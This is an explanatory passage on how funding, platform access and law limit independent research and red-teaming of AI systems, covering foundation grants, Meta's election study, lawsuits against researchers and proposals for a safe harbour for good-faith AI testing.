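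Foundations, like companies, can steer research by choosing which projects to fund. A research group that depends on four or five foundations will learn which proposals they like. Some foundations also owe their wealth to technology, such as the Omidyar Network, which was set up by eBay's founder and helped to pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues. A foundation's conflict of interest is smaller than a company's because it does not usually sell the product under study. The terms of a grant matter as much as its source. A researcher with five years' guaranteed money and the right to publish is more independent than one whose funder can end the grant each year.

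Money does not give researchers access to a company's systems. For their study of the 2020 election, Meta and its academic partners published their plans in advance to show that they would not hide results. But Meta had to approve the experiments, and the independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study, which may have made the platform look safer than it usually was. The EU's Digital Services Act now lets researchers request data from large platforms. Strauss and colleagues want similar access to records of how AI products behave in use.

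Testers who work without a company's help may face legal trouble. Companies' terms of service often forbid the methods testers need, such as trying to make a chatbot break its rules. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023 Elon Musk's company X sued a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. The group had to defend itself until a judge dismissed the case the next year.

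In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and campaigners signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise of protection for people who test AI in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out that people who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have such protections from companies and the US Department of Justice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies not punish good-faith research, even when it embarrasses them. Testers would have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. Without these conditions, criminals could seek protection by claiming to be researchers.

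American law still leaves some AI research unprotected. The US Copyright Office considered exempting AI research from the ban on getting round digital locks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the office acknowledged the problem but granted no exemption. Someone who bypasses encryption to test a system for bias, rather than for security flaws, may still violate the ban and also faces a risk under anti-hacking law.

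HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, has written a voluntary framework for authorising and protecting research on AI, as MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* reports. The framework can help testers now, but only with companies that adopt it. A company with something to hide has little reason to adopt it, and only a change in the law would protect the people who test that company's products.
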